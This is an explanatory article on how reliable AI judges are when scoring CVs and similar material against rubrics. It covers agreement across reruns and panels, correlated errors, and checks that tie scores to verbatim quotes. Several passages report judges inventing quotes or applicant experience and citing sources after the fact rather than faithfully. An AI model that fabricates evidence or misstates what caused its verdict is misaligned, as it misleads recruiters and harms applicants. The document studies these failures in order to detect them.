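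|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

When at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Many of these errors did not depend on the prompt. Participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tried the question.

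Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions twice and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although with so few questions, chance could explain some of the drop. GPT-4.1 mini settled on the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models also avoided option D, whatever it contained. A rubric's levels are also listed in some order, so an AI judge could favor or avoid a level because of its position, and rerunning the same prompt would reproduce that bias.

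In a smaller check, Ding asked three Claude models 48 science questions, ten times each. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, and its agreement correlated more strongly with correctness (0.74, against 0.44 for Opus). Ding calls this check exploratory because it had few samples and no control over the temperature.

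The main study also has limits, most of which Ding states. It covers one provider and two sets of questions with fixed answers. Nobody recorded the exact model versions, though when Ding reran 48 questions on a recorded version, GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed more than mini's did, at the same accuracy. Some of the science questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make a correct model look confidently wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and doesn't reason at length before it answers, as many later models do. The 48% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a current model, especially on easier material.

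### Most errors of a good model can be consistent ones

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested stronger models on questions that the models mostly got right. The researchers, from the investment company Vanguard, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and a set of calculations based on financial tables, 200 from each of four sources. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating, or adding irrelevant text. For each type of change, they made three variants and scored how consistent the answers to the original and the variants were, from 0 if all four differed to 1 if all four matched. They counted 0.8 or more as high.

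| Consistency | Observations | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Consistency clearly helped to identify errors. The odds of an error were about eight times higher in the low-consistency group, and accepting only the high-consistency answers cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But the accepted group still contained 60% of all the errors, partly because it contained 90% of the observations. If consistency were unrelated to errors, that group would have contained about 90% of them. Used as a two-level confidence label, the groups have an AUROC of about 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination.

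In 77.7% of the high-consistency errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to the original question and every variant, so rewording the question would not have exposed them. Raising the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1 only reduced consistently wrong answers from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. This is partly because of how consistency is measured. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, a single differing answer lowers the score to 0.59, so every threshold between 0.6 and 1 accepts the same cases.

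The proportion of errors hidden this way also depended on the material. It was 48% on the easier of two exam levels and 83% on the calculations, where the model had to produce its own number. These percentages are less precise than 23,170 observations would suggest, because the observations reuse the same 800 questions in different forms.

### Why wrong answers agree

Suppose a judge has a 90% probability of giving an 8 to a CV that deserves a 5. Ten independent runs will produce about nine 8s, because each run draws from the same lopsided distribution.

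Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of a model's agreement on wrong answers can be explained by independent draws from its usual mix of answers. They took batches of samples in which the most common answer was wrong, and used other batches on the same question to estimate how often the model gave the right answer and each of the wrong ones. They then simulated independent draws at those rates, kept the simulated batches in which the most common answer was wrong, and compared the level of agreement in the simulated and real batches.

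On Ding's data, the simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement for the science questions and 59% to 78% for the mathematics questions. On new samples from five open-weight models, they reproduced essentially all of the agreement. A stable preference for one wrong answer to a question is therefore enough to explain most agreement on wrong answers. The participants' different prompts may account for the rest in Ding's data, because a preference that varies between prompts makes samples within a batch more alike than they are in the simulations. The study doesn't explain where the preferences come from.

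Voting can also reduce accuracy when a judge has a stable preference for a wrong score. If a judge gives the right score in 40% of runs and one particular wrong score in the other 60%, a single run is right 40% of the time, but the most common score over eleven runs is right only 25% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports this effect on the science questions with Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. Voting over 64 samples lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the 198 questions. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because a few questions improved a lot. With Llama-3-8B, answers with at least 75% agreement were right 29% of the time, no better than answers with less than 50% agreement.

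### Why different models make the same mistakes

Using different models should help if each has its own wrong preferences. The Vanguard study checked this on 4,264 observations that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had in common. Both models were wrong on 282 of them, 6.3 times the roughly 45 expected if their errors were independent. The study instead reports a ratio of 3.5, which compares the 45 with only the 159 observations on which both models were consistently wrong. The 6.3 is the fairer comparison because the 45 is an expectation for all shared errors.

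Some of that overlap occurs because the same questions are hard for both models. But the models can also choose the same wrong answer. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%). The expected rate was 38%, given how often each model chose each letter.

To see what correlated errors do to a panel, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

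$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only as much as $1/0.39$, or 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. How hard people found the items explained little of this gap. On two further datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the panel.

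The nine models gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with the 0.02% expected if the models' errors were independent. Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence of a correct verdict than nine matching votes would suggest. Disagreement was a strong warning, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one model disagreed. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies.

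Models' errors are also correlated when they rate CVs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV and a job description, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. At 0.65, twenty models would give about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The true number is probably higher, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error for every model and raises the measured correlation.

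This also limits what ten judges could achieve in the essay audit. The standard deviation drops from 98 points to 31, but it measures spread around the score a very large panel would give. If all the judges are too harsh in the same way, that panel's score will be too harsh as well.

### From exam answers to rubric scores

The evidence from Ding, the Vanguard researchers, Bahuguna and the study of wrong consensus comes from question answering, and Kohli's comes from a similar classification task. A CV score can be slightly wrong, such as a 7 where the experts give 6, whereas an exam answer is either right or wrong. The experts may also disagree with one another, and a judge may repeat a score only because it uses few of the available scores. So percentages such as 48% or 60% don't apply to CV screening, but the split into bias and variance does, because it holds for any numerical score.

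*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* provides the most direct evidence on rubric scores. It compared scores from the decision model JEV and three language models with human ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On all seven sets of material with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On essays by learners of English, agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large differences count more than small ones.

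The judges share a bias on the essays. Human raters put 36% of the ratings in the top two of five levels, but no judge put more than 4.2% there. The researchers rounded half-levels up when they averaged the raters' scores, which widens the gap but can't account for all of it. The confidence JEV returns with each verdict had an AUROC of 0.49 on the essays, no better than chance, and between 0.57 and 0.70 on the other six sets.

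The researchers then took JEV's most confident errors, twelve from each set, and checked the language models' verdicts on the same cases. 96% of those verdicts gave the same wrong level as JEV, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. Some of these errors may be defensible judgements, because the human raters had usually disagreed on those cases too. The judges also read rewritten rubrics that might have left out conventions the raters knew. The bias on the essays isn't inevitable, since a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human level on 51% of the essay ratings, about as often as a single human rater matched the others. JEV and the language models matched it on 13% to 30%.

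Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written financial reports, three models and three experienced financial analysts each checked 4,052 rubric items. The models disagreed on 616 items, and the analysts also disagreed on 60% of those. Across all the items, pairs of analysts agreed 81% of the time, so the three analysts disagreed on at most about 28%. A "low" confidence label on an item that divides the models may therefore mean that the rubric is vague, which further scoring wouldn't fix.

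### Reliability statistics that describe the applicants

Developers who have no human ratings sometimes turn to statistics from educational testing, which can seem to measure a judge's accuracy. One is KR-20, which shows how consistently the items on a yes-or-no checklist rank the answers:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

In the KR-20 formula, $J$ is the number of items, $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. No term separates the scorer's mistakes from real differences between the answers. On Zhu's constructed science answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

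*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests a judge with several versions of the prompt and treats a "marginal reliability" below 0.7 as a sign that the model is not fit to be a judge. Like the ICC, marginal reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the items scored. Zhu objects that the result therefore depends on which items the judge scores. Suppose the error variance is always 1. For a mixed pool of applicants whose quality has a variance of 4, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8, so the judge passes. For a shortlist with a variance of 1, the reliability is 1/2, so the same judge fails even though its errors are the same size.

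Zhu recommends also computing any such statistic on the correct verdicts, to see what a perfect scorer would get. That requires a sample with correct verdicts, and a developer who has one can measure the judge's errors directly. In Zhu's data, the judge almost always erred by giving too much credit. It credited answers with 10.4% of the points they left out and missed only 0.1% of the points they made. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those lines would be a sensible first step.

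### The same facts in a different style

An applicant normally submits only one version of a CV. If its style raises or lowers the score, it does so in every run, so reruns can't detect this bias. Chen and Xiao's tests with rewritten CVs show that a model can usually recognise the better applicant and still be influenced by style. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the language models they tested, put the stronger applicant first in 78.1% of the pairs with a known order, but 29.6% of its comparisons came out differently when only the presentation changed.

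By contrast, a simple keyword-matching formula was the most stable system, but it put the stronger applicant first in only 48.8% of pairs. Presentation changed just 4.0% of its comparisons, partly because the rewriting kept most of the keywords. Gemma-2-2B became more accurate but less stable when the researchers prompted it in the chat format it was trained on. The share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from 28.7% to 57.6%, while the share of comparisons that changed with presentation rose from 36.3% to 45.6%.

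For Qwen2.5-7B, the kind of layout damage caused by file conversion changed 47% of comparisons, AI-polished prose changed 40%, and extra wording changed 25%. An applicant whose PDF converts badly could therefore receive a consistent but misleading score, and a label based on reruns would mark it as high confidence.

### What agreement is still good for

Human reviewers can use agreement to find the cases most likely to be wrong. In the Vanguard data, the low-consistency group made up 10% of the observations and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing a random 10% would have found about 10% of the errors. If reviewers had corrected every error in the low-consistency group, the overall error rate would have fallen from 8.7% to 5.2%.

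Tracking agreement can also save computation, because once one answer is far ahead, more samples rarely change which answer is most common. In Ding's simulation, stopping when a consensus emerged took about 20 samples per question on average, compared with 50 in the original tests, and the error rate was the same. Bahuguna drew eight samples first and went on to 64 only if fewer than 75% agreed. This used 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, with almost no change in accuracy.

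Sending the uncertain cases to another model is less dependable. When Ding simulated passing low-agreement questions from cheaper models to GPT-4.1, accuracy reached 36% at best, while GPT-4.1 mini alone would have reached 40%. GPT-4.1 was no better at those questions. In the rubric study, passing JEV's uncertain verdicts to a language model matched the best language model at less than half its cost on seven of nine sets of material. But it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, because the models often made the same mistakes.

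To find the steady errors, someone has to rate a sample of the high-agreement cases as well. At the Vanguard study's error rate of 5.8%, a random sample of 200 such cases would contain about 12 errors.

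## How can a quotation from the material support a score?

In evidence grounding, a developer checks a score against the CV itself by having the judge quote the words behind each part of its score, then testing those quotes. Like repeated scoring, this needs no reference rating, but it can expose a judge that consistently awards points for experience the applicant never mentioned. Reruns and panels can't expose an error that every run repeats, because they only compare scores with other scores.

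### From rubric to evidence signal

The developer first splits the rubric into criteria narrow enough for one passage to support, such as "has drafted contracts" rather than "suitable for the role". For each criterion, the judge returns points and a passage copied from the CV, or "no evidence found". Without that last option, the judge would have to give a quote even when the CV contains nothing relevant. Asking for the passage before the points makes sense, though the judge may still settle on a score first and then find a quote for it.

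Ordinary code then searches the CV for an exact match to each passage. It must search only the CV, because the prompt also contains the job description, and a phrase copied from there could otherwise pass as the applicant's own. A similar mix-up occurred in *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026), which used a language model to extract information and supporting quotes from workshop transcripts. Strict hallucinations made up 1.2% of the output, but the error rate rose to 12.4% when the researchers also counted partial matches and wrongly coded remarks by the workshop's facilitators.

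Passages that pass the verbatim check then go through a relevance check. A separate model call receives the criterion and the passage, without the first judge's points or reasoning, and decides whether the passage is relevant to the criterion. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, ran a check of this kind on answers to clinical questions. Their checker agreed closely with two human annotators on 70 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for one and 0.81 for the other (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), although both annotators co-wrote the paper. If the judge quoted the placeholder that stood in for a degree in one of the London test CVs, the quote would pass the verbatim check, but a relevance check should reject it.

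The last step is to count how much of the score rests on passages that passed both checks. Let $a_j$ be the points awarded for criterion $j$. Let $v_j$ be 1 if the quoted passage occurs in the CV and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r_j$ be 1 if the passage is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The evidence signal is

$$E = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j r_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose an applicant for the legal officer's job submits a CV with these lines: "LLB Law, University of Leeds, 2016. Legal adviser at a housing charity, 2018–2024. Drafted and negotiated supplier contracts. Advised tenants on rent arrears." The judge awards up to five points on each of four criteria.

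| Criterion | Points | Passage quoted by the judge | In the CV? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law degree | 5 | "LLB Law, University of Leeds, 2016" | Yes | Yes |
| Contract drafting | 4 | "Drafted and negotiated supplier contracts" | Yes | Yes |
| Data protection | 3 | "Advised tenants on rent arrears" | Yes | No |
| Managing staff | 4 | "Managed a team of four paralegals" | No | Not checked |

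The applicant gets 16 of 20 points, or 8.0 out of 10. With the verbatim check alone, 12 of the 16 points would remain, for a signal of 0.75. Adding the relevance check leaves 9 points (5 + 4), which lowers the signal to 0.56.

The 56% is the share of points backed by a checked passage, not the chance that the score is right. The other 44% have no checked passage behind them, and the recruiter can see which points they are. Here those seven points decide the outcome, because the applicant meets a cutoff of 6 with them but would score 4.5 without them.

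The system can score the two criteria again and pass them to a person if they fail a second time. It shouldn't simply deduct the points, because the CV may contain a better passage that the judge didn't quote.

The signal also doesn't detect credit that the judge wrongly withheld. If the judge overlooks the applicant's contract work and gives 0 for it, there is no quote to check, and $E$ doesn't change. If the total score is zero, $E$ is undefined. Evidence grounding is therefore best at finding undeserved credit, which was nearly the only kind of error in Zhu's tests with constructed science answers.

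### What counts as a match

The simplest verbatim check tests whether the quote is an exact substring of the CV. It rejects many genuine quotes because models make small formatting changes when they copy text, such as straightening curly quotation marks, replacing a long dash with a hyphen, or dropping a line break.

Developers therefore normalise both texts before comparing them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put Unicode characters into a standard form, convert everything to lower case, unify quotation marks and dashes, reduce each run of spaces to one, and strip list bullets and table markup. How much to normalise depends on the material. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) removes all spaces, which is harmless in Chinese. In English, this would make "not able to manage" identical to "notable to manage".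 Removing all punctuation is just as risky for a programmer's CV, since "C++" and "C#" both become "C".

Quote checks can also fail because of how text is extracted from PDFs. A two-column CV can come out with its columns interleaved, and a word split across lines can keep its hyphen. If the model corrects "man- agement" to "management" when it quotes, a genuine quote fails the check. Some text may also be missing. For *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) converted more than 114,000 research papers with an open-source tool that replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders. The check should run on the same extracted text that the judge read, but somebody should also compare that text with the original, because a quote can exactly match a garbled extraction.

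Models also join separate pieces of text with an ellipsis. Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept such a quote if at least two fragments of ten or more characters occur in the source in the right order. A false statement can pass this test. For example, if a CV says "I was responsible for the office diary and reported to the head of a team of 12 lawyers," the quote "I was responsible for … a team of 12 lawyers" passes. It is safer to treat each fragment as a separate quote and show the reader the words in between.

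Fuzzy matching accepts a quote if enough of its words match the source. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are novel, counts a fragment as found when at least 60% of its tokens match. If a judgement that earlier work refutes a paper's novelty has no verified quote, the system downgrades it automatically. Fuzzy matching tolerates extraction errors, but it treats all words as equally important. If a CV contains "managed a team of 2 lawyers for five years" and the judge quotes "managed a team of 12 lawyers for five years", eight of the nine words match (89%), so the quote would pass an 80% threshold. If the judge drops "no" from "I have no experience of managing a legal team", every word of the quote still occurs in the source, so it would pass at any threshold. A developer who needs fuzzy matching can at least require numbers and negations to match exactly.

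### How often models misquote and invent

Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models answered 222 questions and had to attach a verbatim quote to each clinical claim. The table shows the share of quotes that passed for seven of the models.

| Model | Exact match | After normalising | Also allowing ellipses |
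|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 58.9% | 66.2% |

The strongest models rarely misquoted, while some cheap ones failed on about a third of their quotes even under the lenient rules. Most of the verified quotes were at least somewhat relevant to the claim, though many covered only part of it. The researchers call their set-up close to a best case because they wrote the questions from the guidelines and so knew the guidelines contained the answers.

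Results were worse on other material, even with the same model. GPT-5.4 reproduced only 46.9% of its quotes verbatim from transcripts of Chinese parent-teacher interviews, and 59.4% when the researchers ignored punctuation. The test used only ten transcripts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0% on them, so the material alone can't explain GPT-5.4's result. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered real veterinary questions from up to ten research articles each. The share of quotes that matched exactly ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4.

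A quotation can fail to match because of a changed comma, a paraphrase or an invention, so these failure rates overstate fabrication. Researchers also use very different measures. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2026) examined 300 evaluation metrics in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measures fabrication by asking models about things the documents don't contain. Code generated the documents from a database, so any specific answer to such a question had to be fabricated. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open-weight models fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other top models to 5–7%. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 tokens every model tested exceeded 10%. Skill at finding facts did little to prevent fabrication. Qwen3 235B answered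 about 90% of all the questions correctly at the shortest length but fabricated answers to more than 20% of the questions that had no answer.

Roig's figures are for answers rather than quotes, and they exclude the leading proprietary models. A CV is far shorter than 32,000 tokens, which should lower the rate. But Roig's test resembles asking a judge for proof of management experience that the CV doesn't mention, and even a rate of 1% would affect many applicants on a large platform.

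### Copying by position

Developers can avoid misquotation by having code copy the quote instead of asking the model to write it. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) describes a system that extracts information from CVs this way. Code numbers the lines of the text, the model returns only a range, such as lines 15 to 25, and code copies those lines. The model can still choose the wrong lines, but it can't paraphrase them, and a pair of numbers is faster and cheaper to generate than a paragraph.

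Positions are worth storing even when the model writes out its quotes. Once the verbatim check finds a quote in the CV, the system can save the positions of its first and last characters and highlight the quote there, so that a recruiter sees the sentences around it. Positions also distinguish between two occurrences of the same phrase, such as "managed a team" under two different jobs.

Recski and colleagues extract evidence without generating text. Their classifier, with 150 million parameters, takes a question and a passage from a research paper and labels each token as evidence or not. Code then copies out the stretches labelled as evidence, dropping any shorter than ten characters and merging those at most 20 characters apart. They trained the classifier on about 21,000 examples labelled by a larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, and compared it with language models prompted to quote evidence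 verbatim, using 100 question-passage pairs they had annotated by hand.

| System | Selected words that were relevant | Relevant words that it selected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 65% | 45% | 54 |
| GLM-5 | 45% | 54% | 49 |
| Mistral Small, prompted for broader passages | 34% | 73% | 47 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one figure, where 100 is the best possible. The classifier did better mainly because it more often selected nothing. Of the 100 passages, 53 contained no relevant evidence, and the classifier selected nothing for 60, compared with 35 for Mistral. The test was very small, with only twenty questions, and none of the material was a CV.

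For CV scoring, recall (the middle column) matters at least as much as F1. A classifier that finds 45% of the relevant words could miss experience that the applicant described, and a judge that sees only the extracted text would mark the applicant down. One solution is to let the judge read the whole CV and use the extractor as a second search, especially for criteria where the judge found no evidence.

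With extraction, every passage comes from the CV, so the verbatim check always passes and $v_j$ is always 1. This prevents invented quotes like the one about four paralegals, but it also means they can no longer serve as a warning. The evidence signal then depends entirely on the relevance check.

### Locking the rubric before scoring

A judge that interprets the rubric afresh for each CV may look for different evidence each time. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling the interpretation in advance. A language model converts the rubric into a fixed set of traits, a checklist and rules about evidence. The system uses this same version for all the material and stores it with a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.

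The judge then marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). For each trait it also returns a set number of quotes, each with the number of the sentence it comes from, and code checks that the quote occurs in that sentence. In the January version, code also calculates the trait score. If $\mu_k$ is the average mark for trait $k$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the scale goes from 1 to $S$, then

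$$s_k = \text{round}\bigl(1 + (S-1)\mu_k\bigr)$$

Five items marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2 earn 8 of 10 possible marks, so $\mu_k$ is 0.8 and the score on a six-point scale is 5. If too few quotes pass the check, the system caps the score just below a set threshold, so with a threshold of 4, this 5 would become a 3.

With a cap like this, it matters a great deal exactly how quotes are matched to the material. Suppose each trait needs two valid quotes and misquotes occur independently. About 5% of traits would lose at least one quote and risk the cap at GPT-5.4's pass rate of 97.4% on the clinical guidelines, compared with 52% at Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 69.0%.

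The revised version recognises that some criteria don't fit into a sentence. It sorts checklist items into four types:

- Items such as a claim or a spelling error need a quoted sentence.
- Items such as the development of an argument need a paragraph.
- Items such as overall flow need a short diagnosis with supporting passages.
- Items that no short quote could justify lower the confidence or go to a person.

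Locking a rubric keeps it stable, but its quality still depends on the conversion that produced it, and locking doesn't show which conversion is best. When the researchers had GPT-4o convert a rubric for summaries three times, the number of items needing a sentence quote averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

A final stage adjusts the results to a sample of human scores. The table shows GPT-4o mini's agreement with human scores when the adjustment uses 200 human-scored examples. Agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which large differences count more.

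| Material | Direct scoring, adjusted the same way | RULERS | RULERS without quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.509 |
| Summaries | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.374 |
| Text written from data | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.561 |

The complete method does better on all four but uses two to four times as many tokens. With only 100 examples for the adjustment, it did worse than direct scoring on the summaries. Essay length could also account for part of the large gains on essays, because human markers often give longer essays higher marks. In the researchers' worked example, the final stage receives the essay's length along with the trait scores, whereas for the competing methods it received only their final scores.

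Removing the quotes lowered agreement every time, but on the first three sets the drop was smaller than the standard error of the result without quotes. Quotes make a score easier to inspect, but the evidence that they make it more accurate is weak. A confidence label would also need evidence on whether scores with failed quotes are wrong more often, but the experiments compare whole methods and do not measure this.

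### Confidence from a single written analysis

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) does test this kind of signal against errors. It describes a method from the job-search company Indeed, designed for judges that check AI-written text against a source. At Indeed, a judge might check whether the generated statement "the candidate has 5 years of Python experience" matches the CV. The judge lists the claims, looks for evidence for each one, marks it as verified or fabricated, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. VERDI then analyses the judge's written reasoning without calling the judge again.

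It calculates three main signals. Step-verdict alignment is the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the verdict. Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side. The evidence grounding score is the share of quoted text that occurs in the source, weighted by length. A fuzzy match of 80% counts as found. A logistic regression fitted to human labels combines these signals with four simple counts: the length of the analysis, hedging words, negations and quotes.

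On public tests with GPT-4.1 mini, VERDI's AUROC was 0.72 for checking summaries of news articles, 0.74 for general facts and 0.91 for scientific claims. A method that samples five lines of reasoning and measures their agreement had an AUROC of 0.58 on the same general facts and cost five times as much. When both methods were tested on the same 500 summary cases, their results were almost the same (0.67 and 0.65).

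Indeed's own data, with roughly 370 to 480 cases per rubric, shows where the method works. The columns give AUROC for three signals from GPT-4.1 mini, followed by VERDI with GPT-5.4 mini.

| What the judge checks | Token probability | Stated confidence | VERDI | VERDI, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims match the source | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Dates, quantities and similar details match | 0.71 | – | 0.92 | 0.88 |
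| The skills mentioned are relevant | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| The text contains any claims to check | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| The text is logically plausible | 0.91 | – | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| The text doesn't overpromise | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.46 | – |

VERDI works best when the judge has to compare specific claims with a document. It did slightly worse than chance on overpromising, where asking the model for its confidence worked better. Its near-perfect results for grammar mean little, because GPT-5.4 mini made only about three errors in 475 cases. A CV rubric will usually mix both kinds of criterion. "Has a law degree" resembles the factual rubrics, while "communicates persuasively" leaves the judge much less to check against the CV.

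Flagging 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts on the first three rubrics caught 71% to 88% of its errors. The researchers report these figures at the threshold that best separated errors from correct verdicts, so results on new cases would probably be somewhat worse.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the quotes, because the study gives no separate result for the evidence grounding score. On Indeed's data for GPT-4.1 mini, the four simple counts alone had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the three main signals and 0.83 for all seven together. But the simple counts transferred poorly to other kinds of material, so a developer can't rely on them without refitting.

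A correct verdict can also have low step-verdict alignment, a weakness in the design that the paper's CV example illustrates. A generated text makes three claims about a candidate. The judge verifies two, finds no support for "Led cross-functional team of 12", and correctly answers "no", because its instructions require that answer when any claim is fabricated. Only one of the three steps points towards "no", so alignment is 1/3 by the paper's definition, although the example gives it as 2/3. With one fabricated claim among ten, a correct "no" would have an alignment of only 0.1. The signal still helped in practice. When the judge checked whether claims matched their source, average alignment was 0.93 for correct verdicts and 0.69 for errors.

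Some errors can't be detected from the reasoning alone. On the general facts, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8, because the judge misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from that mistake.

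## What does a genuine quotation leave unproved?

Suppose the judge gives the legal officer's CV 4 of 5 points for contract drafting and quotes "Drafted and negotiated supplier contracts". The quote passes the verbatim and relevance checks, so the applicant did write those words and they concern contracts. The 4 can still be unfounded for any of three reasons. A low score raises a fourth problem, because the judge may have nothing to quote.

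| Gap | How it could arise with this CV |
|---|---|
| The quote didn't cause the score | The judge gives 4 points because of the job title "Legal adviser", then finds a line about contracts |
| The judge ignored a contrary passage | A later line reads "Outside solicitors handled all contract work from 2019" |
| The quoted statement is false | The applicant only filed the contracts |
| There is nothing to quote | The judge gives 0 for managing staff because it found no mention of it |

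### Supporting a statement and causing it

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew the distinction behind the first gap. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them with citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one.

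The output looks the same either way, so the test has to change the input. The researchers had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then added a few words from a cited statement to a different passage and ran the question again. Those few words don't make the passage a source for the statement, so a model that now cites it is probably matching words. Among answers that repeated the original statement, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if it had been cited for something else.

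These figures have no control, so they may include passages the model would have cited anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 and subtracted how often the model cites the same passage without the added words. For passages the model had not cited before, this control rate is zero, since removing the words restores the original input. For passages it had cited for another sentence, the control rate was 100%. Counting all citations to those passages gave 79% to 90%, but this only reflected how the researchers had chosen the passages. The rate was 11% to 20% when they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had copied.

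The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to a previously uncited passage after the researchers added four words to that passage.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
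| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
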